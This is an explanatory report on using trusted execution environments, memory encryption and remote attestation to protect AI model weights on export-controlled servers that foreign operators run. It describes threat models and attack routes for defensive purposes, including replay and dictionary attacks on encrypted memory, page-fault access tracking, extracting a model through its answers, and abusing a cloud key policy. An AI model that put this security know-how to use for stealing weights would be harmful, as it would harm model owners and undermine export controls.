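# Trusted execution environments for protecting AI model weights on export-controlled hardware

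## Why model weights are exposed on machines that someone else runs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose code and data should be unreadable and unalterable even by whoever runs the machine (a cloud provider, a data-centre company, or a customer with servers on its own premises). AI developers and policy researchers propose using TEEs to run valuable AI models in data centres that the developers do not control, including those abroad that use export-controlled hardware. Export-controlled hardware means advanced AI chips, and the servers containing them, that need a US licence for some destinations, users or uses. Once such a server runs in another country, it is subject to another government's law, and a foreign company often runs it.

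A current AI model is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed during inference, when the model answers questions. Jang (2025) wrote in *American AI Exports Program Comments*, a submission to the US Department of Commerce, that a copy of the weights is for practical purposes a copy of the model.

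*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US policy research organisation RAND, compares what it takes to build a model with what it takes to use a stolen one. A rival building a comparable model from scratch needs chips, training data and know-how. Training alone cost an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which is the plan of the model's calculations, and computing power to run the model, which at 2024 prices cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions, and the developer cannot recall the copy. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most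 capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

Weights are also easier to guard than a developer's other secrets, because they form one large file that few people need to read in full. Techniques and design know-how, such as a model's architecture, are harder to protect because an engineer can remember them and reveal them in a brief conversation, which a TEE can do little to prevent. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers this problem.

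The largest AI models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. At one byte each, one trillion weights make a file of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network link of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, can transfer that file in 800 seconds, about 13 minutes.

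A developer that controls its own building can protect a large weights file by limiting how much data leaves. For systems that must withstand state-sponsored groups, RAND suggested cables or other hardware that cap the total data leaving the protected area at perhaps 5 percent of the size of the weights per year. A 1-terabyte model would then take twenty years to leak through the network, at an average of about 1.6 kilobytes per second. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly over this measure, with some calling it very useful and others saying it would cripple legitimate use. A developer can hardly impose such a cap on a machine that someone else runs, because the operator chooses the cables.

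### Where ordinary encryption stops

Security engineers distinguish between data at rest, which is stored on a disk, data in transit, which is moving across a network, and data in use, which is in a computer's memory and processor while a program works on it. Ordinary encryption protects data at rest and in transit well. A model owner can encrypt the weights, send them to an overseas data centre and store them on a disk there, and nobody without the key can read them.

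To run a model, the processor must multiply by its weights, which requires them in unencrypted form, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out. The machine therefore decrypts the weights into memory, and in a commercial service they stay there for as long as the service runs. On an ordinary server, the operating system and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones) can read that memory, and so can the people who administer either.

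The industry uses "confidential computing" to mean protecting data in use by processing it inside an attested TEE, one whose hardware signs a statement of which software the TEE has loaded. Inside the TEE, the chip computes on unencrypted weights, and the TEE blocks everyone else's access to them. Jang describes the weights as remaining encrypted even while the chip processes them, which is a convenient shorthand but not quite right.

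Homomorphic encryption could protect model weights without a TEE, but it is extremely slow. It lets a server compute on encrypted data without holding the key, because adding or multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum or product. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, used it to run GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). With all their optimisations, the prompt took 4,630 seconds and each generated token then took 544 seconds, whereas the same chip produces such a token in milliseconds without encryption. Most of the time per token goes into "bootstrapping", a refresh that an encrypted number needs after a limited number of multiplications. Each token required 1,072 refreshes, at 0.37 seconds each.

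Some encrypted computation is also possible with larger models. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) passed a 128-token input through a model with 8 billion weights in 366 seconds, again on one H100. That time covers a single pass and excludes the loop that picks each token and feeds it back in.

More importantly, both systems protect the user's prompt from the server, but the server holds the weights unencrypted. Fan and colleagues expressly exclude the weights from what they protect. Encrypting the weights too would require more computation, because most of the large multiplications would combine two encrypted numbers instead of one encrypted and one plain number. The answers would also be encrypted under a key that the operator must not have, so the model owner would probably have to take part in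 every reply.

Secure multi-party computation, a related family of methods, can hide both the prompt from the model's owner and the model from the user. Fan and colleagues note that these protocols need continuous communication between the parties during the calculation, so a model owner would have to keep its own servers working alongside the remote ones. This removes much of the reason for placing the model on remote servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that homomorphic encryption was not yet usable at the scale and speed of AI inference, and the 2026 measurements don't change that assessment.

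### Three parties and four attackers

Inference on a rented or exported machine involves three parties, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe what each wants. The model owner, usually the company that trained the model, wants to hide the weights and architecture from both the operator and the user. The user wants to hide prompts and answers from both the operator and the model owner. The operator has no secret of its own, but it wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see their secrets, which is worth money to a company that sells computing to cautious customers.

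Protecting prompts and protecting weights are separate design problems, and a system may solve one without the other. A cloud service that advertises confidential AI may keep its users' data private without protecting the model owner's weights. When a bank or a ministry runs a purchased model on its own premises, it is both operator and user, and the model owner is the only other party. NVIDIA, which designs most of the GPUs in question, describes a standing conflict in the market between model providers, who protect their weights by serving answers only through their own cloud, and many business customers, who want to process data in environments they control.

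Whether a TEE resolves the conflict depends on who attacks it and from where. Four attackers recur throughout the discussion of TEEs and weights.

A *remote intruder* has no authorized access and breaks in over the network, using stolen passwords or software flaws. An intruder who gains control of the operating system can read whatever the operating system can.

A *malicious administrator* works for the operator and holds a legitimate privileged login. He can copy a virtual machine's memory or install altered system software, but he does not open the server's case. The operator may be honest, because an outside attacker can bribe or extort an employee or plant a job candidate. RAND lists all three as ways to steal weights.

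With nobody else in the building to stop them, an *operator with physical access* can fit an interposer (a device that sits between a processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic), measure a chip's power use, or take a server to a laboratory and work on it for months.

The *host state* is the government of the country where the machine is located. It can order the operator to do any of these things and keep it secret, or seize the hardware and give it to its intelligence service.

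Analysts of AI data centres generally take the stronger of these attackers seriously. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) includes capable nation states and sophisticated insiders in its threat model. Jang writes that local operators and state actors with administrative or physical access to data centres abroad might extract weights during inference or training.

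### RAND's five security levels

Much of this debate's vocabulary comes from a 2024 RAND report. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. The vectors include unpatched software, bribery, wiretaps, armed break-ins and military takeover. The experts rated how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, on a scale of 1 to 5, and RAND defined one security level (SL) for each class.

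| Level | What the system should stop | Typical attackers | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | None specified |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professional efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | None specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 2 |
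| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The few operations that the strongest states put first | 8 |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also has every measure of SL1 to SL3. At SL1 to SL4, a system "can likely thwart" the attackers defined for its level, while at SL5 one could only "plausibly" claim that it does. RAND considered SL5 unattainable in 2024.

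The security levels and their scores rest on expert judgement. The scores are rough averages, and the experts agreed far more about weak attackers than about strong ones. On SL4 and SL5, some experts thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Most later documents use the levels as a common language for security targets, but the levels do not measure how secure a system is.

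On confidential computing the experts agreed overwhelmingly. They saw it as the next strategic step for protecting weights, though still immature in mid-2024, and RAND placed it among the measures for SL4, and so for SL5 as well. The advice came with three conditions:

- The TEE has to include protection against physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights has to originate inside the TEE and stay there.
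- The TEE may run only code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs the model's response, and it must have no way to output the weights or the key.

RAND noted that GPU implementations at the time lacked the physical protection it recommended. Model owners therefore could not yet buy a GPU TEE that met this recommendation, which is the one TEE advocates cite most often. A year later, Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeated the three conditions as requirements for models at SL4 and SL5.

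The advice is also difficult to apply to exported machines because RAND wrote it mainly for AI companies guarding their own weights. Confidential computing was one of dozens of measures it recommended. Others at SL4 include guards on every route to the servers, a ban on phones and laptops nearby, and complete logs of who entered. In a foreign data centre, these measures would be carried out by the operator, who is a potential attacker, so the TEE alone has to provide the protection that RAND spread over four independent layers.

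The analysis of state attackers also applies only partly here, because it mostly assumes a foreign intelligence service that steals in secret. RAND warned that organisations would have a much harder time in countries whose intelligence services use the power of the state on their own soil. A host state has that power, and can enter a building without elite hacking skills.

RAND has published more since, but has not settled the matter. Its web guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, which is undated but mentions August 2025, lists commercial products and repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". (Strictly, an enclave is a TEE that holds a single program.) This is a vendor's slogan, so it is weak evidence, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2024 remark about GPUs.

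RAND's more substantial follow-up, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models, with strict partitioning, data diodes (devices that let data pass in one direction only) and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as specified. RAND now holds that such facilities can be built today with proven technology, a marked change from 2024. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but concedes that fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most other uses. Because the design depends on controlling physical access, it offers little to a model owner whose adversary owns the building.

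*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first revision of a standard that would turn the definition of SL5 into requirements for AI data centres.

### What no TEE can protect

A TEE that met all three of the 2024 conditions would still protect only one copy of the weights, on one machine, from people who try to read that copy directly.

Securing a particular copy of a model's weights has no value once the developer has published them, so RAND excluded such models from its report. There are many of them. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. A rule that required TEEs for every AI workload would cover a good deal of computing that has no secret weights to protect.

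Unpublished weights usually exist in more than one place, because training leaves intermediate versions behind, research teams make working copies, and people forget to delete temporary files. RAND lists these less secure copies as a separate attack vector and cites precedents from other fields, such as the theft of a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee's laptop that held records on 17.5 million people. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise warn that insecure backups can defeat the protection a TEE provides. If the developer trains a model outside a TEE, unencrypted weights exist on its own storage before the first encrypted copy leaves for a data centre abroad. To keep a thief from targeting those weights instead, the developer can destroy them once the encrypted version exists, or train inside a TEE from the start.

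The remaining route is through the model's answers, which a TEE must release for the service to be useful. An attacker can send a model many questions and train a new model on the replies, a technique called distillation. The new model doesn't contain the original weights, but it may reproduce much of what they can do. In model extraction, the attacker instead tries to calculate the weights themselves from the replies. With only ordinary customer access, researchers have used this method to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the matrix that links tokens to the model's internal numbers. Whether anyone could extract a whole model is unclear, and the experts RAND asked gave answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

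The usual defences are to limit how many prompts one account may send and to monitor prompts for suspicious patterns. RAND recommends both from SL3 upwards. If the same TEE also hides users' prompts from the model owner, the owner can't monitor them unless the monitoring program runs inside the TEE too.

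## How a processor shuts out the machine's operator

On a processor with a TEE, the weights are unencrypted only inside the processor chip. To keep the operator away from them, the chip blocks other software from accessing the TEE's data and encrypts that data before sending it to separate memory chips. Most of the arithmetic in AI happens on accelerators, which are specialised chips such as GPUs. But the server's main processor, where chip makers developed TEEs, starts the job and usually handles the weights first.

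Isolation in the strict sense means two things. Nothing outside the TEE can read its private memory or its registers (the small stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on). And when a program inside the TEE reads a private location, it gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. AMD (2020) made the second condition the basic principle of SEV-SNP, its TEE for whole virtual machines. The two conditions together amount to three guarantees:

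- *Confidentiality*: outsiders cannot read the data.
- *Integrity*: outsiders cannot change the data without detection.
- *Freshness*: outsiders cannot put back an old copy of the data without detection.

An attacker can break freshness without any key by recording encrypted data and writing it back later (a replay attack). Suppose a program in a TEE counts how many prompts a customer has left, to slow attempts to copy the model through its answers. The operator records the encrypted count at 1,000, waits until the count reaches zero, and restores the old copy.

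The code that handles the weights needs replay protection, even though the weights don't change during inference. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) describes an attacker who first loads a forged program into a TEE and records its encrypted image. The attacker then loads the genuine program and overwrites part of it with the recording. Without replay protection, the processor would keep reporting the genuine program's identity while running the forged code.

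### One write, from core to memory chip

In an SEV-SNP virtual machine, a single write takes this path:

1. The program writes a value to an address. The virtual machine's own operating system keeps a table that translates the address into a location in the virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor keeps a second table that translates this location into a real place in the memory chips.
2. Because an untrusted hypervisor controls the second table, the processor checks the result against the Reverse Map Table. This has one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of memory, recording who owns the page and at which location in the owner's memory it belongs. If anything doesn't match, the processor refuses the write and raises an error.
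3. The value goes into the cache, a fast memory on the processor chip, in unencrypted form.
4. When the cache needs the space, the value leaves through the memory controller, which handles traffic with the memory chips. An engine on this path encrypts it with AES, a standard cipher, under a key that belongs to this virtual machine alone.
5. The encrypted value (the ciphertext) crosses the wires on the circuit board and stays in the memory chip until the program needs it again.

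The key stays behind. A hardware random number generator creates it, and dedicated registers that software cannot read directly hold it.

The hypervisor can still assign pages and edit its own table, so it could try to move one of the virtual machine's locations to a different page halfway through a job. To detect this, AMD lets only the virtual machine mark a page as validated in the Reverse Map Table. A newly assigned page starts unmarked. If the virtual machine accesses a location it has already validated and gets an error about a missing mark, the hypervisor has swapped the page, and the virtual machine can stop.

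Intel's TDX also isolates whole virtual machines, but it puts the check in a different place. The upper bits of a memory address carry a number that selects the encryption key (Intel, 2026). Only a small Intel program called the TDX module, which runs in its own processor mode, can use the numbers reserved for TEEs. Each 64-byte line of memory also carries an ownership bit. If the hypervisor reads a line that belongs to a TEE, the processor returns a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. The hypervisor can still overwrite the full line, but the virtual machine gets an error when it next reads that line.

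Intel's SGX isolates single programs in enclaves, and all the enclaves on a machine share one encryption key. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021) explains that access checks alone separate enclaves from each other and from ordinary software. Encryption protects data that leaves the chip.

### Whom each design excludes, and what it trusts

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must be correct for the protection to hold. A flaw anywhere in it can expose the weights, so a smaller base is generally safer.

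SGX has the smallest trusted base of the major designs. It excludes the operating system, the hypervisor and every other program outside the enclave, and Gueron writes that the only hardware or software left to trust is the inside of the processor. A model owner also has to trust the code inside the enclave, including any libraries it uses. SGX is less convenient than some later designs. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that early TEEs such as SGX required purpose-built software, whereas a confidential virtual machine (a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine) runs ordinary applications.

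SEV-SNP excludes the hypervisor, the host's start-up firmware and device drivers, the other virtual machines and all plug-in devices from its trusted base. AMD assumes that they are malicious and may work together. For the first two versions of SEV, from 2016 and 2017, AMD assumed only that the hypervisor had bugs, not that it was malicious. The trusted base of SEV-SNP consists of the processor, a separate security processor on the same chip with its firmware, and everything inside the virtual machine. TDX has nearly the same trusted base, with the TDX module in place of AMD's security processor.

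With either design, the virtual machine normally contains a complete operating system, which becomes part of the code that must be trusted. The Linux source code runs to tens of millions of lines, although any one machine loads only a fraction of them. Anyone who can log in to that system as an administrator can read the weights, so the model owner has to supply a system image that gives the operator no way to log in. SEV-SNP partly addresses the problem of having so much trusted code, because it can divide a virtual machine into four privilege levels. A small security layer at the top level can then restrict what the operating system below it may do.

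Amazon Web Services (AWS) relies on its own server hardware and hypervisor, which it calls the Nitro System. AWS designed Nitro to keep its staff from accessing customers' virtual machines, and it guarantees this in its terms of service. Customers can also split off an isolated virtual machine, called a Nitro Enclave, from one they already rent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that people outside a cloud company can hardly verify such restrictions for themselves, though a third party has verified Nitro's.

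The trusted base of Nitro therefore includes AWS as a company, which builds the hardware, writes the hypervisor and runs the data centre. Nitro may help a model owner a good deal if they trust AWS but worry about a rogue administrator. It provides little protection against AWS itself, and none for chips in another company's building.

Arm, which designs processors for other companies to build, has two relevant designs. TrustZone divides a processor's memory into a normal and a secure "world" and keeps ordinary software out of the secure one. It mainly protects small pieces of code on phones and similar devices. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture protects whole virtual machines, which Arm calls realms, from the hypervisor. A small piece of trusted firmware manages the realms, much as the TDX module does on Intel's chips. Anyone relying on the architecture must also trust the company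 that turned Arm's design into a chip.

### Which guarantees hold against whom

SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP all aim to provide confidentiality, integrity and freshness against hostile software, leaving side channels aside (information that leaks through timing, memory access patterns and the like). They differ in what they offer against someone who can reach the memory chips or the wires that lead to them:

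| Design | Confidentiality | Integrity | Freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early SGX (desktop and small server chips) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Server SGX and TDX, standard mode | Partial | No | No |
| Server SGX and TDX, cryptographic integrity mode | Partial | Partial | No |
| SEV-SNP | Partial | No | No |

Nitro and Arm's architecture are missing because the protection of memory depends on which processor AWS or the chip maker uses.

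"Partial" confidentiality means that the encryption holds against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, as in a cold boot attack, where someone pulls the memory chips out of a machine and reads them elsewhere. It is weaker against an attacker who watches the memory while the program keeps changing it. In 2021, Johnson and colleagues entered "yes" with a footnote for server SGX, but Intel's 2026 table lists the same kind of encryption as "partial".

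In cryptographic integrity mode, the processor computes a short authentication code from each 64-byte line's ciphertext, its address and a secret key, and stores the code with the line. An attacker who alters the line can't compute a matching code. Intel gives the code's length as 28 bits in one place and 29 in another, so a random guess succeeds about once in 268 million or 537 million attempts. The code takes up space that the memory otherwise uses to correct errors, so the mode makes a server somewhat less reliable.

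An authentication code cannot provide freshness, because an attacker can record a line of memory with its code and later restore both. The check then passes because the old code matches the old data (Wang, Kotra and colleagues, 2024, *Counter-light Memory Encryption*).

Some official descriptions include more protection. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes TDX as protecting virtual machines from "the host and physical attacks", and an Intel support page calls the memory of current enclaves "integrity-protected". Intel's own table fully supports the integrity claim only against software attacks.

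AMD places attacks on the memory wires of a running machine outside SEV-SNP's scope because it considers them very complex and dependent on extensive local access. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for confidential computing on clusters of servers, therefore trusts whoever houses the machine not to attack the hardware, but distrusts whoever runs the hypervisor. The paper acknowledges that in a cloud these are usually the same company. Trusting the operator not to attack the hardware may be reasonable for a large cloud provider with a reputation to lose, but it is much harder to justify for an operator under the orders of a hostile host state.

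### Why server chips gave up the integrity tree

Early SGX provided freshness against physical attackers by counting writes. Each 64-byte line of protected memory had a counter that went up with every write, and the line's authentication code covered both the counter and the data. There were too many counters to keep on the processor, so they were stored in ordinary memory, where an attacker could restore an old line together with its old authentication code and counter.

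The processor therefore protected the counters in groups of eight, with an authentication code that depended on a counter one level up. It protected those counters in the same way, and so on up to a few counters at the root, which it stored on the chip. An attacker who replayed old data also had to replay the counters above it, but could not alter the ones on the chip. At the first mismatch, the processor discarded the data and blocked all further memory traffic, so the machine hung until someone restarted it with new keys.

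The protected region was small. Gueron gives a default size of 128 megabytes, including the tree, and *SecScale* (2024) puts the limit for early enclaves at 128 to 256 megabytes, which it attributes to the loss of speed. A 1-terabyte weights file is thousands of times larger. According to Johnson and colleagues, each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, so going from 128 megabytes to 1 terabyte takes five more levels. When the relevant counters are not in a cache, the processor has to fetch them from memory level by level before it can trust the data. The tree also takes up 1.6 to 3.2 percent of memory, even in the compact versions that Wang and colleagues cite.

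By then customers wanted to put whole applications into enclaves and to use servers with several processors. Intel dropped the tree from its server chips and kept only encryption. Wang and colleagues found that encryption on an Intel server processor added 10 nanoseconds to each access that went to memory and slowed programs with irregular access patterns by 9 percent on average. Inference probably slows less, because it reads the weights in long, regular sequences that the processor can fetch ahead of time.

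The change allowed enclaves to hold large models. Some of Intel's server chips support up to 512 gigabytes of enclave memory per processor, or 1 terabyte in a two-processor server. Intel deprecated the early version of SGX in its 11th and 12th generation desktop processors, so the first row of the table describes a discontinued line.

The tree had also stopped an attack that needs no hardware tools, in which software writes into protected memory through an unprotected address that leads to the same place in the memory chips (an alias). Johnson and colleagues describe two replacements for this protection. One bit per memory line, stored in the error-correction area, records whether an enclave wrote the line last, and trusted firmware checks at start-up that no two protected addresses overlap. Both work against software attacks, the threat Intel had in mind for cloud servers. The model owner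 therefore lost little protection against a malicious administrator when Intel removed the tree, but server SGX provides neither integrity nor freshness against an operator with physical access.

### Deterministic encryption

Without counters, the encryption depends only on the key, the address and the data. It is deterministic, which means that the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext for as long as the key stays the same. Suppose a program stores a yes-or-no answer at address 100 and updates it four times, while someone records the traffic on the memory wires:

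| Write | Value at address 100 | Ciphertext on the wires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 7F3A |
| 2 | no | C210 |
| 3 | no | C210 |
| 4 | yes | 7F3A |

The observer has no key, but he can tell that the second and third answers are the same and that the fourth repeats the first. If he learns that the first answer was "yes", he knows all four. The encryption also depends on the address, so "yes" at address 200 would give a different ciphertext, such as 0B9E, and the observer has to match ciphertexts to answers separately for each address. In early SGX, the encryption also depended on the counter, so the second "no" would have looked unrelated to the first.

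Real processors encrypt each 64-byte line as four 16-byte blocks. A dictionary is practical when a block has few possible values or the attacker can choose them. Weights are a poor target because a service writes them into memory once and then only reads them, and because 16 bytes of weights can take an enormous number of values. Small values that a program often rewrites are more exposed, and some of them occur in calculations with secret keys. Intel acknowledges that researchers built such a dictionary with a device on the memory wires and used it against SGX's attestation keys, which a TEE uses to prove its identity to a remote party.

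The SEV-SNP design of 2020 lets the hypervisor read a virtual machine's encrypted pages, because AMD relied on the encryption to keep their contents secret. A malicious administrator could therefore use software to record the ciphertext as it changes, without attaching a device to the memory wires. TDX prevents this by returning a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext.

Intel suggests that programs mix random values into sensitive data on every write. This works, but it takes extra memory, and the programmer has to know which data needs this protection.

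### What the operator keeps

A TEE leaves the operator in charge of the machine, so a model owner cannot use one to keep a service running against the operator's will. The hypervisor decides when a virtual machine runs and for how long, and AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always take back control or end the virtual machine. Cloud operators also have administration tools that can shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's services. None of this reveals the weights by itself. The processor makes new keys when it restarts, so switching the machine off leaves only unreadable ciphertext.

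All input and output also go through the operator. A confidential virtual machine has to send and receive data through shared pages that its private key does not protect, so its software must encrypt network traffic and disks separately. The operator can still delay or discard the data, and see how much passes and when.

The hypervisor can also use its table of memory locations to monitor a program. It can mark a page as absent, so that the program's next access to that page causes a page fault and hands control to the hypervisor. By repeating this, the operator learns the order in which the program uses its pages, but not what they contain. An observer on the memory wires can similarly track accesses to individual 64-byte lines. Gueron says that hiding these access patterns was never a goal of early SGX, and AMD also leaves this protection out of SEV-SNP's scope.

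AMD argues that such patterns mostly reveal which program is running, and that customers usually care more about their data. This is less reassuring for a model owner, because a model's architecture is also a secret. The order and size of memory accesses may reveal the number and size of a model's layers. In models that use only some of their weights for each token, the choice of weights depends on the prompt, so the pattern could also reveal something about what the user wrote.

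### Secure boot, trusted platform modules and hardware security modules

Servers often have other security hardware that sales material and policy proposals mention alongside TEEs. These devices differ in whether they protect weights while a model is computing with them.

Secure boot keeps out altered system software but does not shut out the machine's operator. At start-up, the firmware checks the signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. Once the approved operating system is running, it and its administrator can access the weights as easily as on an ordinary server.

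A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security component, often a small separate chip, that stores a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each piece of software loaded at start-up and can sign the list of hashes. A remote model owner can use the list to detect changes to the operating system. The TPM can also store a few keys, but it does not encrypt or isolate the main memory that holds the weights.

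A hardware security module (HSM) protects secrets during computation, and the better ones are built to resist physical tampering. It holds cryptographic keys and uses them on request, for instance to sign a document, without releasing them. But it performs only a fixed set of small operations and lacks the memory and speed to run a large model. A model owner can keep an HSM on its own premises to guard the key that decrypts the weights. To run the model elsewhere, the owner has to release that key to the remote machine, after which the secrecy of the weights depends on the TEE.

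## Attestation and the release of decryption keys

A model owner that sends encrypted weights abroad can hold back the decryption key until it has evidence that the receiving machine contains a genuine TEE and that the TEE has loaded the agreed software. Attestation provides this evidence. The processor signs a statement of what the TEE has loaded, and the owner checks the signature remotely.

### Measurement, quote, certificate chain and nonce

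A *measurement* is a cryptographic hash of the software and settings loaded into a TEE. If the operator changes a single instruction, the measurement changes completely, and nobody can practically find two inputs with the same hash.

One hash can cover a whole system if each layer of software checks the next. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on the TEEs behind WhatsApp's AI features, describes such a chain on AMD processors. AMD's security processor hashes the firmware, the Linux kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small start-up file system. The start-up file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it. A program in the main file system then checks the applications in the same way.

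A *quote* contains a measurement and facts such as the firmware version, all signed by the hardware. AMD's security processor signs it directly. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps on Intel's TDX. The processor first produces a report with an authentication code that only the same machine can check. A special Intel enclave then verifies the code and signs the report's contents with a key whose signatures outsiders can verify. The report passes through the hypervisor on its way to this enclave, and the code exposes any change the hypervisor makes.

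A signature is only useful if the owner knows whose key made it. A *certificate chain* links the chip's signing key to the chip maker. AMD uses its root key to sign a certificate for an intermediate key, then uses the intermediate key to sign a certificate for each chip's key. The owner needs to know only the public half of the root key in advance, but must trust AMD to certify only genuine chips.

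A *nonce* is a random number that the owner picks for a single request. The software in the TEE puts the nonce into a small free field of the quote before the hardware signs the quote. If the owner finds its nonce there, the hardware must have made the quote after the request.

### One key release, step by step

Suppose an AI lab wants to run a model in a foreign data centre. The steps below follow the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, with a nonce added.

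1. *The lab prepares the files.* It builds the software image for the TEE, records the image's measurement, and encrypts the weights with a random data key. It sends the image and the encrypted weights abroad and keeps the data key. The operator can read the image, so a key hidden in it would soon be in the operator's hands.
2. *The operator starts the TEE, and the hardware measures the image.* Without a measurement, the operator could start an altered image that decrypts the weights and writes them to a disk.
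3. *The TEE asks the lab's key service for a nonce.* Without one, an attacker who had once extracted a TEE's private key could submit the matching quote again for years. Each time, the service would send him a data key that he could open.
4. *The TEE makes a temporary key pair in its private memory.* Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but decrypting takes the private key. If the operator supplied the pair, he could decrypt the service's reply.
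5. *The hardware signs the measurement, the nonce and the public key together.* If the signature left out the public key, the operator could take a genuine quote and attach a public key of his own. The service would then encrypt the data key for him.
6. *The key service checks the quote.* It verifies the signature and the certificate chain, and compares the nonce and the measurement with the values it expects. Without the chain, any computer could sign a perfect-looking quote with a home-made key. The service also has to reject old firmware and any TEE running in debug mode, in which an attacker can monitor the software inside.
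7. *The service encrypts the data key with the TEE's public key and returns it.* The reply crosses the operator's network, where the operator could copy an unencrypted key.
8. *The TEE recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in its private memory.*

The operator has the encrypted weights from the start and can keep a copy forever. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of attackers who store encrypted weights until someone leaks the key or breaks the cipher. The data key therefore has to stay secret for as long as the weights are valuable, even if the lab ends the contract after a year.

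Refusing to release a key also has no effect until the next time the TEE starts. A TEE that already holds the weights can keep using them unless its own software periodically requests permission to continue and stops if it doesn't receive it.

### Where the key service can sit

Most systems use envelope encryption, which involves two keys. The data key encrypts the weights, and the key-encryption key, which never leaves the key service, encrypts ("wraps") the data key. The lab can store and send the wrapped data key alongside the weights. When the TEE starts, it sends the wrapped key and its quote to the service, which unwraps the data key and returns it encrypted with the TEE's public key. The lab can replace the key-encryption key by rewrapping the data key, which is only a few bytes, without re-encrypting a terabyte of weights.

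Whoever controls the key service can decrypt the weights, so its location matters as much as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the service.

The lab can use the key service of the cloud company that hosts the model. This is the most convenient choice, because some of these services already support rules such as "decrypt only for a TEE with this measurement". But an administrator can change the rule. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account at Amazon Web Services. He finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the key that protects them, and edits the policy to give himself permission to decrypt. The service then decrypts the weights for him, so he never has to attack the TEE. The cloud company could do the same without stealing an account, since it runs the key service's machines.

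If the lab runs the key-release service on its own machine, on its own premises, a cloud administrator can't reach it. But the lab has to build the service securely, protect its connection to the data centre, and write software that validates quotes correctly, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call a challenging task with potential pitfalls. The lab's staff can still change the release policy, so an attacker may bribe or deceive one of them.

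Some companies use an outside attestation service to check quotes. According to its *Confidential Computing Primer*, the AI developer Cohere uses Intel Trust Authority for its product Model Vault Encrypted. This saves a developer from writing the verification software, but a fault in the service could cause the key to be released to the wrong machine.

*Inside the TEE.* The TEE can generate the key itself and never release it, as RAND advises for SL4 and SL5. The release described above falls short of that advice, because the lab makes the data key and sends it abroad. However, some TEEs based on virtual machines have no permanent private storage, so the key is lost when the machine stops. The lab could keep one TEE running permanently to hold the key in encrypted memory, but the operator could shut it down. The lab would also lose its chance to refuse the key at each start, because no outside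 service would be involved.

For a machine in another country, the owner's premises seem the best of these choices. The lab can log every key release there. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the service offline and connecting it only when a TEE has to start.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* applies the same separation to a model provider whose secret model runs on a customer's machines. The provider sets the release policy, a key-release authority enforces it, and the platform operator never gets the keys or the unencrypted weights. NVIDIA says the design does not protect against threats such as a compromised key-release administrator, vulnerable inference code inside the TEE, side channels and physical attack.

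When the lab replaces a flawed image of its inference software, it must also remove the old image's measurement from the list of approved measurements. Otherwise, an attacker can start the old image, pass every check, receive the data key and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

### Where a valid quote is not enough

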